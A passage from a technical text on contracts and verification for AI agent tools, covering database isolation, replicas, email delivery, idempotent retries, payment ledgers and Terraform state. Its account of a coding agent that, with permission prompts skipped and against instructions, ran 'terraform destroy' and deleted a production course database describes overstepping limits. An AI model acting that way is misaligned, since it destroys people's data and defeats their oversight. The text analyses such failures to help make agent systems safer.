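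Alternatively, a runtime could treat the listing, the model's reasoning and the removal as one long transaction. *CoAgent* (2026) objects that blocking or aborting agents wastes long and expensive inference. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends locks for workloads where wasted inference is a bigger loss than missed collaboration, provided the agent acquires the lock before it reads. An agent that fails to get the lock then stops before running most of its inference. The same paper found a gap in a runtime that used snapshot isolation. The runtime checked at commit time whether an operation's inputs had changed, but skipped this check for operations that wrote nothing. It therefore never checked an agent that only read data and passed its conclusions to other agents. In 3% of sessions, such an agent's decisions reached other agents without any validated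 write.

### Which state a client could have read

Definitions of isolation levels often refer to locks, timestamps or the order of low-level operations, none of which an agent can see. Crooks, Pu and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing is Believing*, define them through states instead. An *execution* puts all the transactions in some order and applies them one by one, which gives a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The state to which a transaction is applied is its *parent state*. For each read, the candidates are the states up to the parent state that contain the value it returned. (If the transaction has already written the value itself, any of these states will do.)

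A database provides an isolation level if there is an execution in which every transaction passes that level's test:

| Level | Test for a transaction |
| --- | --- |
| Strict serializability | The test for serializability, and every transaction that finished before this one began comes earlier in the order |
| Serializability | All its reads could have come from the parent state |
| Snapshot isolation | All its reads could have come from one state s, and nothing it writes changed between s and the parent state |
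| Read committed | Each read could have come from some state up to the parent state |

If Ana's agent goes first in the rota example, s₀ is {Ana, Ben}, s₁ is {Ben} and s₂ is empty. Ben's agent read that Ana was on call, which is true only in s₀, but its parent state is s₁, so it fails the test for serializability. Ana's agent fails the same test if Ben's goes first. Ben's agent passes the test for snapshot isolation, because only Ana's row changed between s₀ and s₁ and the agent writes only to Ben's row.

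This account fits tool contracts well. A Hoare triple requires the operation to change the same state in which the precondition is true. Serializability meets this requirement, but under snapshot isolation, Ben's agent tests its precondition on s₀ and changes s₁, where the precondition is false.

At read committed, an agent's reads may combine into an abstract state that the database was never in. Suppose Ana is on call, Ben isn't, and a manager swaps them in one transaction. An agent that looks up Ben before the swap and Ana after it, in two queries, finds that neither is on call. In the PostgreSQL runs in *TOKI*, reading once before an update and once after it gave such a mixture every time at read committed and never at the stronger levels. Read committed is a common setting, and as of 2017 Crooks and colleagues believed it was the default in almost all SQL databases.

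### Replicas and read-back

Many databases keep copies of the data on several machines. In a common arrangement, one machine, the primary, accepts all writes and passes them on to *replicas*, which answer queries. The delay before a write reaches a replica is the *replica lag*. If a runtime sends its read-back to a replica, this can happen:

| Event | Primary | Replica |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `leave_rota("Ana")` commits and returns success | {Ben, Carl} | {Ana, Ben, Carl} |
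| The runtime reads the rota from the replica | {Ben, Carl} | {Ana, Ben, Carl} |
| The replica receives the change | {Ben, Carl} | {Ben, Carl} |

The runtime concludes from the second row that the call failed, although it succeeded. Retrying does little harm here because the precondition is now false on the primary, but if the tool had inserted a payment, a retry could pay the bill twice. An old value on a replica is consistent with both a failure and a recent success, so the runtime should record the outcome as unknown.

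Some systems promise only *eventual consistency*, meaning all copies will agree at some point after writes stop. This is a liveness property, so no number of failed read-backs can show that a write was lost. Strong consistency means that every reader sees all earlier writes. In *Introducing Meerkat*, Larisch, Halley and Leite explain why it is hard to provide across the more than 330 data centres of the internet company Cloudflare. Servers fail, queues fill up and cables get cut, so the copies can't synchronise reliably.

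Reading from the primary solves the problem when only the primary accepts writes. An option with less overhead is a session guarantee. Crooks and colleagues include a version of snapshot isolation in which each transaction reads a state at least as recent as the client's own earlier transactions in the same session. An agent then always sees its own writes, though not necessarily anyone else's. A runtime that opens a new connection for its read-back may lose this guarantee, because the database can treat the connection as a separate session.

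### What Jepsen found in real databases

All of this assumes that a database provides the isolation level stated in its documentation. Jepsen has tested this for dozens of systems since 2013. Its tests treat a database as an opaque box. They run random operations on a real cluster, often while the testers cut network connections or kill processes, and check the recorded results against a model. They can find errors but can't prove there are none.

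The main test for SQL databases uses lists of numbers. Each row holds one list, and a transaction can read a list or append a number that no other transaction uses. A read that returns [4, 9] therefore shows which transactions wrote to the row and in which order. The checker uses these reads to work out which transactions must come before others and searches for cycles among them. Certain kinds of cycle show that no execution at the promised isolation level could have produced the results.

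Kingsbury (2025), in *Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL 17.4*, applied this test to PostgreSQL clusters that Amazon manages. Such a cluster has one address for reads and writes and another for reads only. The read-only machines don't support serializable transactions, so snapshot isolation is the strongest level available everywhere. Kingsbury caused no faults, but violations of snapshot isolation still appeared every few minutes, in every version from 13.15 to 17.4. One of them involved four transactions:

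| Transaction | Row 89 | Row 90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T1 | Appends 9 | – |
| T2 | Sees the 9 | Doesn't see the 11 |
| T3 | – | Appends 11 |
| T4 | Doesn't see the 9 | Sees the 11 |

T2 read a state in which T1 had happened but T3 had not, and T4 read a state in which T3 had happened but T1 had not. No single sequence of states contains both. If two agents read the rota this way, their records can contradict each other even though each recorded exactly what the database returned.

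AWS responded in *Understanding transaction visibility in PostgreSQL clusters with read replicas*. The behaviour comes from PostgreSQL itself, whose developers have discussed it since at least 2013. When a transaction commits, PostgreSQL records the commit in its log and a little later removes the transaction from a list of pending ones. One transaction can therefore be logged before another but leave the list after it. Queries on the primary see transactions in the order they leave the list, while queries on replicas see them in log order. AWS adds that no data is lost and that applications rarely suffer, which is plausible, since PostgreSQL forces transactions that touch the same rows into an order anyway. But it also notes that if someone restores a database from its log to find out why a query gave a wrong answer, there may be no state on which the query could have run. Anyone who reconstructs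 an agent's decision from a database log has the same problem. Kingsbury suggests using only the read-write address, or including at least one write in every transaction that matters for safety.

The gap between documentation and behaviour was wider for MariaDB Galera Cluster, where every machine accepts writes. Its documentation promised that changes are "instantly replicated to all other nodes", with no replica lag and no lost transactions. In *MariaDB Galera Cluster 12.1.2*, Kingsbury (2026) tested clusters of three machines. Even without faults, a transaction missed a write that the cluster had already acknowledged every few minutes. Healthy clusters also lost updates when one transaction changed a row between another's read and write. MariaDB's *Galera* bug report lists the stale reads as critical and unresolved.

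Galera also lost committed data when all machines crashed at about the same time. In one run, several reads before the crash returned a list ending in 53, 56, 57, 58, 71, but those five numbers were permanently missing after the restart. A read-back before the crash would therefore have confirmed writes that the database then lost. The main cause was a setting that acknowledges commits before the data is on disk, which the documentation recommended as safe for clusters. With the stricter setting, losses were rare but still occurred.

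ParticleDB, a database designed for AI agents, advertised "Full ACID", which normally includes full isolation, directly above a line that promised only snapshot isolation. *ParticleDB 1.1.4* (Kingsbury, 2026) reports 96 issues in the database, most of which could occur with just one server, one client and no faults. The database sometimes accepted a request for a particular isolation level but silently ignored it, because a startup option set the level. Some rows were invisible to certain queries and impossible to delete, so a view could not have served as an abstraction function. Even at the strongest setting, "serializable", the last version tested still lost updates. Orkes, which makes ParticleDB and paid for the tests, has since released a version that it says fixes the remaining problems. The website also described the database as "formally proven", but no specification was available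 during the tests, so outsiders could not tell which properties the proof covered or whether it applied to the actual code.

In *Orkes Conductor 5.3.2*, Kingsbury (2026) tested another Orkes product, which runs multi-step workflows, and found that it sometimes marked a workflow as completed although its tasks had never run. Orkes has fixed this too.

These tests are less informative about queries such as the `oncall` view. The tests of the Amazon and MariaDB clusters looked up rows by their keys, but the view selects rows by a condition, so its result also depends on the rows that don't match. Jepsen explains in a note on this problem that an empty result may mean the query read either an old version of a row or a newer one that fails the condition, and each possibility implies a different order of transactions. Passing the list test is therefore only partial evidence that a rule about how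 many people are on call will hold.

### What a database contract has to state

The first version of `leave_rota` had two lines. A version that holds up with other agents and replicas around needs several more:

```
leave_rota(person)
  isolation       serializable, with all checks and the write
                  in one transaction
  reads from      the primary
  other writers   also use serializable transactions, may add anyone,
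                  and remove people only through this tool

  precondition    person ∈ oncall, and oncall has at least two members
  if committed    oncall′ = oncall without person
  if aborted      this call has changed nothing
  if no reply     unknown
```

The isolation level has to apply to the other writers as well. Suppose Ana's agent removes her from the rota in a serializable transaction, while an administrator's script removes Ben under snapshot isolation. If the agent comes first in the order, it reads its parent state, {Ana, Ben}, and passes the serializability test. The script's parent state is then {Ben}, but the script still reads {Ana, Ben}, which the weaker snapshot isolation test allows. Each transaction has the isolation level its author asked for, but the rota ends up empty.

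The contract's line about other writers also determines how long a conclusion stays true. "Ana is not on call" is certain only at the moment of the commit, because another writer could add her back, just as a colleague restored the deleted message. "Somebody is on call" stays true afterwards, because other writers can only add people or make removals that leave at least one person. If the administrator may run any `UPDATE` on the table, that conclusion is also certain only at the moment of the commit.

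Tools that only read need a contract too. If `list_on_call` reads from a replica, its postcondition can't guarantee that the reply equals the current `oncall`. At best, it can guarantee that the reply equals `oncall` at some earlier moment, and it can limit how much earlier only if someone measures the replicas' lag and takes slow ones out of service. Under parallel snapshot isolation, the weaker level that Kingsbury thinks Amazon's clusters may provide, the contract can't guarantee even that, because the reads need not all come from one state.

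The first three lines of the contract belong to the trusted base. A new database version, a different startup option or an added replica can make them false without any change to the tool's code, so whoever is responsible for them has to check them again after each such change.

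## External services: what a response establishes

An administrator can look up a database's version, its startup options and the rows themselves. When an agent sends email through a commercial provider or pays with a virtual card, nobody on the agent's side can inspect the system state. The runtime sees only its own requests and the replies, so it can't compute α(c), because it doesn't have c. It can only work out which system states are compatible with what it has seen:

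```
a reply r establishes P   if   P is true in every system state
                               in which the runtime could have seen r
```

Here r can also be "no reply". The meaning of "could" depends on a description of the service's behaviour, such as a published standard or the provider's documentation. This description is part of the trusted base. If the service might behave like the fake `delete_file` tool, the reply "deleted" establishes nothing about the disk.

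### What "sent" can mean

Mail servers pass messages to each other with the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). The sending server transmits the text, ends it with a line that contains a single dot, and waits for a reply, usually "250 OK". Under the standard, *SMTP* (Klensin, 2008), a server that sends this reply accepts responsibility for delivering the message or relaying it to another server. It must not lose the message for a frivolous reason such as a crash, and if delivery fails later, it must send a notification to the message's return address. The reply therefore establishes that a server has accepted responsibility for the message, but not that Ana has received it.

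A notification that an email couldn't be delivered can take days to arrive, because a server that can't reach the next one generally keeps trying for at least four or five days. By then the agent has probably finished its task, and a runtime that doesn't read the mailbox at the return address will never receive the notification. The absence of a notification doesn't establish delivery either. Klensin calls it extremely dangerous for servers to drop accepted mail without telling the sender, but the standard permits this in practice for messages that are almost certainly fraudulent or otherwise inappropriate. A draft of the next version, IETF's *SMTP* (2025), keeps the rule about responsibility and also allows a server to discard a message deliberately.

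The list `sent` in the contract for `send_email` could therefore stand for any of these:

| `sent` contains the messages that … | Evidence | What may still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the runtime has tried to send | The runtime's own log | No server has the message |
| the agent's mail server has accepted | "250 OK" to the runtime | The message bounces or disappears |
| Ana's mail server has accepted | "250 OK" to the agent's mail server | The same, one server further on |
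| have reached Ana's mailbox | A "delivered" notice | Ana never opens it |
| Ana's mail program has displayed | A read receipt | Ana was looking elsewhere |
| Ana has read | An answer from Ana about the contents | She misunderstood it |

Each meaning implies the ones above it, so a contract that uses a lower row makes a stronger claim and needs more evidence. "The agent has told Ana that the file is gone" belongs to one of the last two rows, but a typical mail tool provides evidence only for the second row.

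The notices in the fourth row have a standard format. Moore and Vaudreuil (2003), in *An Extensible Message Format for Delivery Status Notifications*, define five values for what a server did with a message. Two of them are less informative than they look:

- *Delivered* means that the message reached the address the sender gave. If that address belongs to a mailing list, the notice establishes that the list software has the message, but not that any member does.
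- *Failed* means that the server has given up. The recipient may still have the message, for a reason that comes up below.
- *Delayed* means that the server is still trying.
- *Relayed* means that the message has gone to a system that doesn't take responsibility for reporting successful delivery, so the runtime may never learn more.
- *Expanded* means that the server has forwarded the message to several further addresses, and more notices may follow.

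Anyone can forge these notices as easily as ordinary email. *Message Disposition Notification* (Hansen and Melnikov, 2017) specifies read receipts, which report what happened to a message after delivery, but a recipient's mail program doesn't have to send one.

An honest contract for a tool that hands messages to a mail server might look like this, with the "pending" outcome from the queued-email example:

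```
send_email(to, body)
  if "250 OK"    accepted′ = accepted followed by (to, body, pending)
  if refused     accepted′ = accepted
  if no reply    unknown
```

### Lost replies

The problem in the last line is nearly as old as internet mail. *Duplicate messages and SMTP* (Partridge, 1988) investigated why people were getting several copies of the same message. After the final dot, the receiving server may have accepted the message before the sending server has received the "250 OK". If the connection breaks during this gap, both servers have an active copy and both will try to deliver it. Partridge thought this might be the second most common cause of duplicates on the internet, after mail loops. The gap often lasted several minutes, because many servers expanded a whole mailing list or wrote to users' mailboxes before they replied.

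From the sender's side, three different situations look the same:

| What happened | What the sender sees | Copies accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The message never fully arrived | No reply | 0 |
| The server accepted it and the reply got lost | No reply | 1 |
| The server is still working on it | No reply | 0 now, perhaps 1 later |

A timeout therefore doesn't establish whether the server has the message. If the runtime records the message as unsent, the record is false in the second row, and if it records the message as sent, the record is false in the first. The correct record includes both possibilities, as with the queue whose order was not yet fixed. Read-back can mislead in the third row, because a query right after the timeout may find nothing even though the message goes out a minute later.

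Partridge proposed that servers reply as soon as the message is safely on disk and that senders wait longer for the reply. The 2008 standard sets the minimum wait at ten minutes and warns that giving up too early typically produces several copies. These measures make duplicates less likely but can't rule them out. Acknowledging the acknowledgement wouldn't rule them out either, since the last message in any exchange can get lost.

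When an SMTP sender can't determine whether a message arrived, its policy is to treat the message as undelivered and send it again. This is sensible for email, where a duplicate is a nuisance and a lost message may be serious, but most people would want the opposite policy for a bank transfer.

Resending also explains why a "failed" notice doesn't rule out delivery. Suppose a server accepts the first copy of a message, but the connection drops before the reply, so the sender tries again. If the first copy reaches Ana and the second fails, say because her mailbox is now full, the sender can get a "failed" notice for a message Ana has already received.

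### Checking before retrying

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, apply these lessons to agents. They call a tool *atomic* if its reply faithfully reports the change of state, and list four ways in which real tools fall short:

- *Timeout after dispatch:* the service has started or even finished the action, but the reply doesn't reach the agent.
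- *Delayed visibility:* the action succeeded, but a read shortly afterwards returns the old state, as happens with a lagging replica.
- *Partial success:* the service carries out only some of the effects and may still return a success code.
- *Stale conflict:* the action fails because somebody else has changed the state since the agent last looked.

Partial success is hard to fit into an ordinary contract. Suppose a tool has to create a customer record, set its status to active and send one welcome message, and the service stops after creating the record. The postcondition is false, but the system's state has changed. A database could roll back the whole operation, whereas an outside service may leave the record in place. The contract then has to define an outcome for every combination of effects that can occur, or treat all of them as unknown.

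Their remedy is a wrapper around each tool, built from two parts. One is a *verifier* that reads the state after an ambiguous reply and answers true, false or unknown. The other is an *idempotency key*, a label that the runtime sends along with a request. If the service supports such keys, it remembers the ones it has seen and produces at most one effect per key, however often the request arrives. A retry is then safe even when nobody knows what happened to the first attempt. The wrapper computes the key like this:

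```
key = hash(agent, type of action, payload, time rounded to an interval)
```

If the agent deliberately sends two identical messages within one interval, this formula gives them the same key, so the service drops one. If the agent makes the call again from scratch in the next interval, the key is new and the service treats the repeat as a new request. A language model might also word the email slightly differently the second time, which changes the payload and therefore the key. It is safer to generate a random identifier once, store it before the first attempt and reuse it for every retry.

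Keys also protect only the step between the runtime and the provider. The provider's server then has to pass the message to Ana's server, and if the "250 OK" gets lost there, the provider's server sends the message again. Ana gets two copies even though the agent's request counted once. A key therefore can't establish the claim "Ana never gets two copies", which was true of the model of `retry_email`.

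### The printed algorithm

In slightly simplified form, the wrapper does the following, where N is the maximum number of retries:

```
call the tool with key k
repeat N times:
    if the reply is a success:             return "success"
    if the reply is a definite failure:    return "failure"
    if the reply is ambiguous:
        wait, then ask the verifier
            true:      return "success"
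            false:     call the tool again with key k
            unknown:   continue with the next round
return "failure"
```

The line for a successful reply accepts the reply without a read-back. But Mansoor and colleagues themselves say that a partial success can return a success code. In that case the verifier, which could have detected the problem, doesn't run, and the wrapper reports that the customer is active when only the record exists.

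The other end of the algorithm has the reverse problem. The experiments used N = 1, which allows only one round. If the verifier answers "unknown", the wrapper returns "failure", so the agent can't tell an unknown outcome from a failed one. If the verifier answers "false", the wrapper calls the tool again and the loop ends. As printed, the algorithm then returns "failure" without checking the reply to the retry, even if the retry worked. The code used in the experiments may well differ, but a wrapper that follows the printed version will report completed actions to agents as failures.

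A better wrapper would check the postcondition after a success too, check it again after a retry, and return one of three results:

```
done        a query shows that every part of the postcondition holds
not done    the service states that it has refused the request
unknown     anything else
```

When a query finds no effect, the runtime should classify the outcome as "unknown", because the effect may have occurred without the query showing it, or may not have occurred yet. If the request had an idempotency key, the runtime can repeat it.

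### 300 simulated runs

Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper in a simulated environment with an agent based on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. One task was to activate a customer and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. At the highest of three fault levels, the simulator injected timeouts with a probability of 35%, delayed visibility with 25%, partial success with 15% and conflicts with 10%. The baseline agent retried directly after an error. With 25 runs for each combination of task, fault level and method, there were 300 runs:

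| Task | Faults | Success: baseline → wrapper | Duplicates: baseline → wrapper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer | Low | 92% → 100% | 20% → 0% |
| Customer | Medium | 84% → 100% | 44% → 16% |
| Customer | High | 64% → 100% | 72% → 20% |
| Invoice | Low | 100% → 100% | 32% → 0% |
| Invoice | Medium | 96% → 96% | 52% → 16% |
| Invoice | High | 96% → 100% | 76% → 20% |

"Duplicates" is the share of runs in which an action that should happen once happened more than once. The wrapper reduced it in all six settings. The paper describes the reduction as significant throughout, but two of the six p-values, for the customer task at low and medium faults, are slightly above 0.05. That isn't surprising with so few runs per setting, and the consistent direction is more persuasive than any single p-value.

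In the third row of the table, every run succeeds even though a fifth of them repeated an action in a task that requires exactly one message. This is possible because the printed postcondition requires only that the customer's status is active and that the activation time is not empty. It doesn't mention the welcome message, so a run that sends three welcome messages or none can still satisfy it.

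If a run counted as a success only when it also had no duplicates, the wrapper would succeed in at most 80% of the customer runs at high faults and the baseline in at most 28%. Leaving duplicates out of the success condition therefore overstates the wrapper's success rate but understates its advantage over the baseline. This is another instance of the adequacy problem, because the verifier correctly checks a condition that omits a third of the task.

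A separate test of the customer task compared three versions of the agent. These results are comparable only with each other:

| Version | Success | Duplicates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retries without checking | about 58% | about 42% |
| Checks and never retries | about 80% | about 20% |
| Checks, then retries if the action seems not to have happened | about 72% | about 28% |

The improvement comes from checking, and adding a retry brought no further gain. The wrapper in the middle row never repeats a call, so the duplicates there presumably arose because the language model called the tool again after the wrapper reported a failure. If so, returning "unknown" instead of "failure", and telling the model not to start over, might prevent more duplicates than a better verifier would.

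Mansoor and colleagues name the simulator's two workflows and hand-written verifiers as the main limitation. A real mail provider may not offer a query that shows whether a message was sent.

### A ledger for payments

Sometimes a runtime can draw a firm conclusion without ever learning what a service did. Ciliberto and colleagues work through an example in which an agent may pay merchants up to a total budget. The payment provider issues single-use virtual cards, each with a spending limit. For each card there are three amounts:

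```
charged  ≤  issued limit  ≤  recorded reservation
```

The runtime keeps the reservations in a ledger, and the provider's records hold the other two amounts. The inequality is the abstraction relation, and it has to hold for every card at every moment. The contract requires total reservations to stay within the budget. Adding up the inequalities for all the cards shows that total charges stay within the budget too, which is what people want.

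Suppose the budget is €1,000:

| Event | Reserved | Issued | Charged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The runtime records card 1 for a hotel, up to €600 | €600 | €0 | €0 |
| The provider issues card 1 | €600 | €600 | €0 |
| The runtime records card 2 for a train company, up to €300 | €900 | €600 | €0 |
| The provider issues card 2, but the reply gets lost | €900 | €900 | €0 |
| The hotel charges €570 | €900 | €900 | €570 |
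| The train company charges €300 | €900 | €900 | €870 |

After the fourth event, the runtime has not established whether card 2 exists. It doesn't need to, because the card's issued limit is either €0 or €300 and the reservation covers either amount. The runtime can send the request again with the same identifier, which the provider treats as an idempotency key.

As with the log of passport disclosures, the runtime has to write the ledger entry before it requests the card. Suppose it instead requests card 2 and crashes before writing the entry. The ledger total is still €600. After a restart, the agent asks for a card of up to €400, and the runtime approves it because 600 + 400 is within the budget. The three cards now have limits of €600, €300 and €400, so merchants can charge €1,300. A crash after writing the entry would at worst waste €300 of the budget on a card that doesn't exist. Recording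 payments only when receipts arrive is worse than either, because no card counts against the budget until someone uses it.

To prove that the inequality always holds, one only has to look at what can change. A new card starts with a reservation and no issued limit, so it satisfies the inequality. Issuing the card raises the limit to at most the reservation. Charges can only rise to the limit, and nothing lowers a reservation or changes an issued limit afterwards. Part of this is up to the runtime, which must be the only program with the credentials for issuing cards. The rest is a demand on the provider:

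- The charges on a card, including fees and repeated charges, never exceed its limit.
- No charge goes through without a card.
- A repeated request with the same identifier doesn't create a second card.

If the provider lets merchants exceed a limit by up to €20, the ledger has to reserve €320 for card 2.

The guarantee also holds after the contract ends. If the hotel charges another €25 for the minibar a week after the agent finishes, the €600 reservation already covers it, as long as nobody can issue new cards and the provider still respects the old limits.

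This safety means the runtime can refuse purchases that the agent could afford. After the last event in the table, the agent has spent €870 and has enough left for another €120, but the runtime refuses because €900 is already reserved. To release the difference, the runtime would need an assurance from the provider that no more charges can arrive on the two cards. The ledger also can't show that anyone has paid for the room, because its entry is the same whether or not the hotel charged the card.

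### A booking that expires

For a claim such as "the traveller has a room", an upper bound is no help. Ciliberto and colleagues' travel agency earns its fee of €300 only when the bookings are in place, so the record has to establish that something is true of the hotel. The runtime stores each confirmation as a pair of a reservation b and an expiry time d. The record describes the world if:

```
for every recorded (b, d):

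    the service has confirmed b until d, and
    if the time is before d, the hotel holds b
```

The two parts can stay true for different lengths of time. If a booking service confirms a room at 10:00 and guarantees it until 18:00, "the service confirmed this room" stays true because it is about the past, like the trading agent's recorded price. The record also establishes that "the hotel is holding the room", but only until 18:00. After that, the hotel may still be holding the room, but the record no longer establishes it. A promise that holds until a stated time is a *lease*. A confirmation with no expiry time or other promise about the future supports only the claim about the past.

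The runtime must record only authentic confirmations and copy the reservation and the time correctly. The booking service and the hotel must keep every confirmed room until the reservation expires, and no check on the message can guarantee that they will. A digital signature can establish that the confirmation came from the service, but if the hotel has overbooked and gives the room away at 15:00, the record is false even though the signature is still valid. This is a failure of fidelity, as the term was used earlier, but the runtime did not cause it.

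A lease can expire between the runtime's check and the start of a payment. Suppose the runtime reads its clock at 17:59:30, finds that the lease is still valid and submits the payment to the agency, but the payment starts at 18:00:10, after the lease has expired. To prevent this, the runtime needs an upper bound on when the payment can start. If the delay is at most a minute, the bound is 18:00:30, which is after the expiry, so the runtime has to refuse and ask for a new confirmation.

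The ledger requires the provider never to exceed a limit, and the booking record requires the hotel to keep doing something for eight hours. A firm commitment is harder to get from the hotel, because a provider can enforce an ordinary payment limit in software, while a room depends on the hotel's staff, its other guests and its plumbing.

### Terraform's state file

Programmers who manage cloud infrastructure have used a recorded state for years, on a larger scale than any agent runtime described so far. With HashiCorp's Terraform, they write configuration files describing the servers, networks and databases they want. `terraform plan` works out the changes needed, `terraform apply` makes them, and `terraform destroy` removes everything Terraform manages.

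To do this, Terraform must track which real object each line of the configuration refers to. According to HashiCorp's *State*, it stores these bindings in a state file, by default on the user's own machine. An entry might link a server called "foo" in the configuration to the object `i-abcd1234` at Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The file also holds a copy of each object's attributes. According to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, early prototypes had no such file and found their objects through tags on the objects themselves. In effect, they computed the abstract state from the system each time. This failed because some cloud providers and some kinds of object don't support tags.

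Terraform's state file can differ from the real infrastructure. HashiCorp's *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform* defines *drift* as a difference between the infrastructure and the configuration, for example after someone changes a server by hand or a server fails. For a tool contract, the important comparison is between the infrastructure and the state file. To keep the file current, Terraform queries the provider before it plans or applies anything and updates the attributes of every object in it. This is slow for large installations, so some users switch it off, and Terraform then relies on the stored copy.

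This refresh reads back only the objects that the state file lists. It detects a change to the size of a listed server, but it doesn't detect servers that are missing from the file. An empty state file therefore passes the refresh without correction, whatever is running in the cloud. The refresh also can't establish whether the file is the one the user intended.

### The deleted course database

Both blind spots contributed to an accident on 26 February 2026, which Alexey Grigorev described in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. He wanted to add a new website to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform, and he let Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code run the commands. The agent had advised him to keep the two projects separate.

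1. Grigorev had a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one. With an empty record, Terraform planned to create the whole infrastructure from scratch. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the command, but some duplicates already existed.
2. He told the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those.
3. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new laptop as an archive. The agent unpacked it, and the old state file replaced the current one. He didn't notice.
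4. The agent proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to finish, on the grounds that Terraform had created the resources. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it run.

The command deleted the course platform's database, network, load balancers and servers. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

| Moment | The state file lists | `terraform destroy` would delete |
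| --- | --- | --- |
| Start on the new laptop | Nothing | Nothing |
| After the interrupted `apply` | The duplicates | The duplicates |
| After the agent unpacks the archive | The course platform | The course platform |

Fortune (2026) gives the setup mistake on the new laptop as the root cause. That mistake started the chain of events, but a missing state file alone would have led only to duplicates. The damage came from a state file that was correct about the database. The objects it listed existed, and a refresh would have confirmed this. `terraform destroy` also followed its contract by removing the objects in the state file. The agent was wrong about which objects those were, and its argument did not distinguish the duplicates from the course platform, because Terraform had created both. Comparing the list of objects that the command was about to delete with the list of duplicates would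 have revealed the error.

In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev adds that the agent was running in a mode that skips permission prompts. He had explicitly told it not to touch production and to show him the list before it deleted anything. He blames himself, not the agent, and thinks the real fault was a process that let the agent reach production at all.

He expected to restore the previous night's backup. AWS's event log correctly showed that a backup had been created at 2 a.m., but like the booking confirmation, it only recorded a past event. Deleting the database had also deleted its automatic backups. The console listed no snapshots, but that didn't prove that none existed. AWS's support staff found one that his account couldn't see and restored it a day later, including a table with 1,943,200 rows.

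Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection, and set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage. He also runs the Terraform commands himself. Every night, a script builds a new database from the latest backup and queries it, so he no longer has to infer from a log entry that the backup works.

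## How the correspondence is checked

Grigorev's nightly script checks only that the latest backup works. Checking a tool contract is a broader task, because an abstraction relation must still hold after every call. People can prove that it does from the code, test it by running the system alongside a model, or monitor it by comparing logs of real runs with the model. How much each method can establish depends mostly on how much of the system they can inspect.

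### A proof about an agent framework

The PocketFlow proof is a forward simulation that uses a function. The verified framework accepts four kinds of action. Its policy allows the agent to read files only inside a workspace folder, call only listed tools, and take only a limited number of steps.

Two functions connect the framework to its abstract specification. One, α, maps the framework's variables to those of the specification. The other, β, maps events to abstract events. The program verifier Dafny checks two lemmas, slightly simplified here:

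```
start:  if v is a start state of the framework, then
        Inv(v) holds and α(v) is a start state of the specification

step:   if Inv(v) holds and the framework can go from v to v′ with event e, then
        Inv(v′) holds and the specification can go from α(v) to α(v′)
        with event β(e)
```

Inv is an invariant that makes the step lemma provable. One of its clauses ties the length of the recorded history to the step counter.

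The proof covers only the events. If `delete_file` is on the list of tools, the proof shows that the agent was allowed to call it, but not what happened to the disk. Moon and Varshney warn that if the interface offers a general shell, the guarantee is only as strong as the shell. The proof would then show little more than that the agent used a permitted tool.

The trusted base includes the policy, α and β, and effect exclusivity (the assumption that every outside effect passes through the modelled interface). It also includes Dafny and its compiler, which turns the verified code into Python, as well as the unverified code that parses the language model's output into an action. The proof does not cover concurrency, timing or hardware. Moon and Varshney also ran the compiled Python on permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

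### The field that nobody wrote to

Language models wrote the specification and the proofs. A model with access to the code may write a specification that just restates it, so Moon and Varshney built an *information barrier*. The step that writes the safety property receives the interface and a template, but not the implementation. They ran their pipeline on two agents with and without the barrier to test its effect.

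The template has a field for the files read and another, `tool_calls`, for the tools called. This suits the first agent, which reads files. The second agent retrieves documents, and its sensitive step is adding a document to a list called `docs_read`. It may do this only if the document is on a list of allowed documents. The template has no field for either list.

| | File-reading agent | Document-retrieving agent |
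| --- | --- | --- |
| With the barrier | The safety property has content | `tool_calls` stands in for `docs_read`, so the property has content |
| Without the barrier | The same, with a few traces of the code | No step writes to `tool_calls`, so the property is vacuously true |

In the bottom right case, the model could see that the agent's documents were not tool calls, so it left `tool_calls` unchanged at every step. The claim that every entry in `tool_calls` is on the allowed list was then a claim about an empty list, like the earlier claim about `exports`. Dafny accepted all the final proofs, and all four runs also passed three automatic checks, or gates:

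- *Resolution:* the specification must parse and have consistent types.
- *Vacuity:* the proof must fail if one strips the invariant down to a basic well-formedness condition and empties the lemmas.
- *Discrimination:* the proof must fail after a language model inserts a plausible modelling error.

The vacuity gate can't detect the empty list. Both mutations change the proof file, so they test whether the simulation proof depends on its invariant and its mapping. The proof did depend on both, but the mutations don't test whether each clause of the safety property ever applies to anything. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that some reachable state has an entry in every field the property mentions.

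The barrier version has a subtler weakness. Its theorem about `tool_calls` is useful only to a reader who knows that the name stands for documents, and a comment in the generated code records this. That comment is part of the abstraction relation, but Dafny ignores comments. Four runs are too few to estimate how often either problem occurs, but the empty list passed every gate the first time anyone tried a template that didn't fit.

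### Letting a model propose the relation

Finding a relation that makes a simulation proof work takes skill. In *Event-B Agent*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) use a language model to find such relations for Event-B, a language in which developers start with an abstract model and add detail in stages. In Event-B, the abstraction relation is called a *gluing invariant*, and it relates the variables of one stage to those of the stage before.

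One of their examples is a program that finds the position of the smallest value in a list f of length n. The abstract model has a result j, which must be that position when the search stops. The detailed model scans the list with an index i. The gluing invariant that the agent wrote is:

```
while searching, if 1 ≤ i ≤ n:
    j is one of the positions 0 to i − 1, and
    f(j) is the smallest value at those positions
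```

The language model first writes the invariant in English and then formalises it. A model checker looks for a counterexample within set bounds. If it finds none, theorem provers try to prove the invariant, and the agent adopts it only if they succeed. When a proof fails, the agent repairs the formal model, the proof or both, and replays the earlier proofs after each change to the model.

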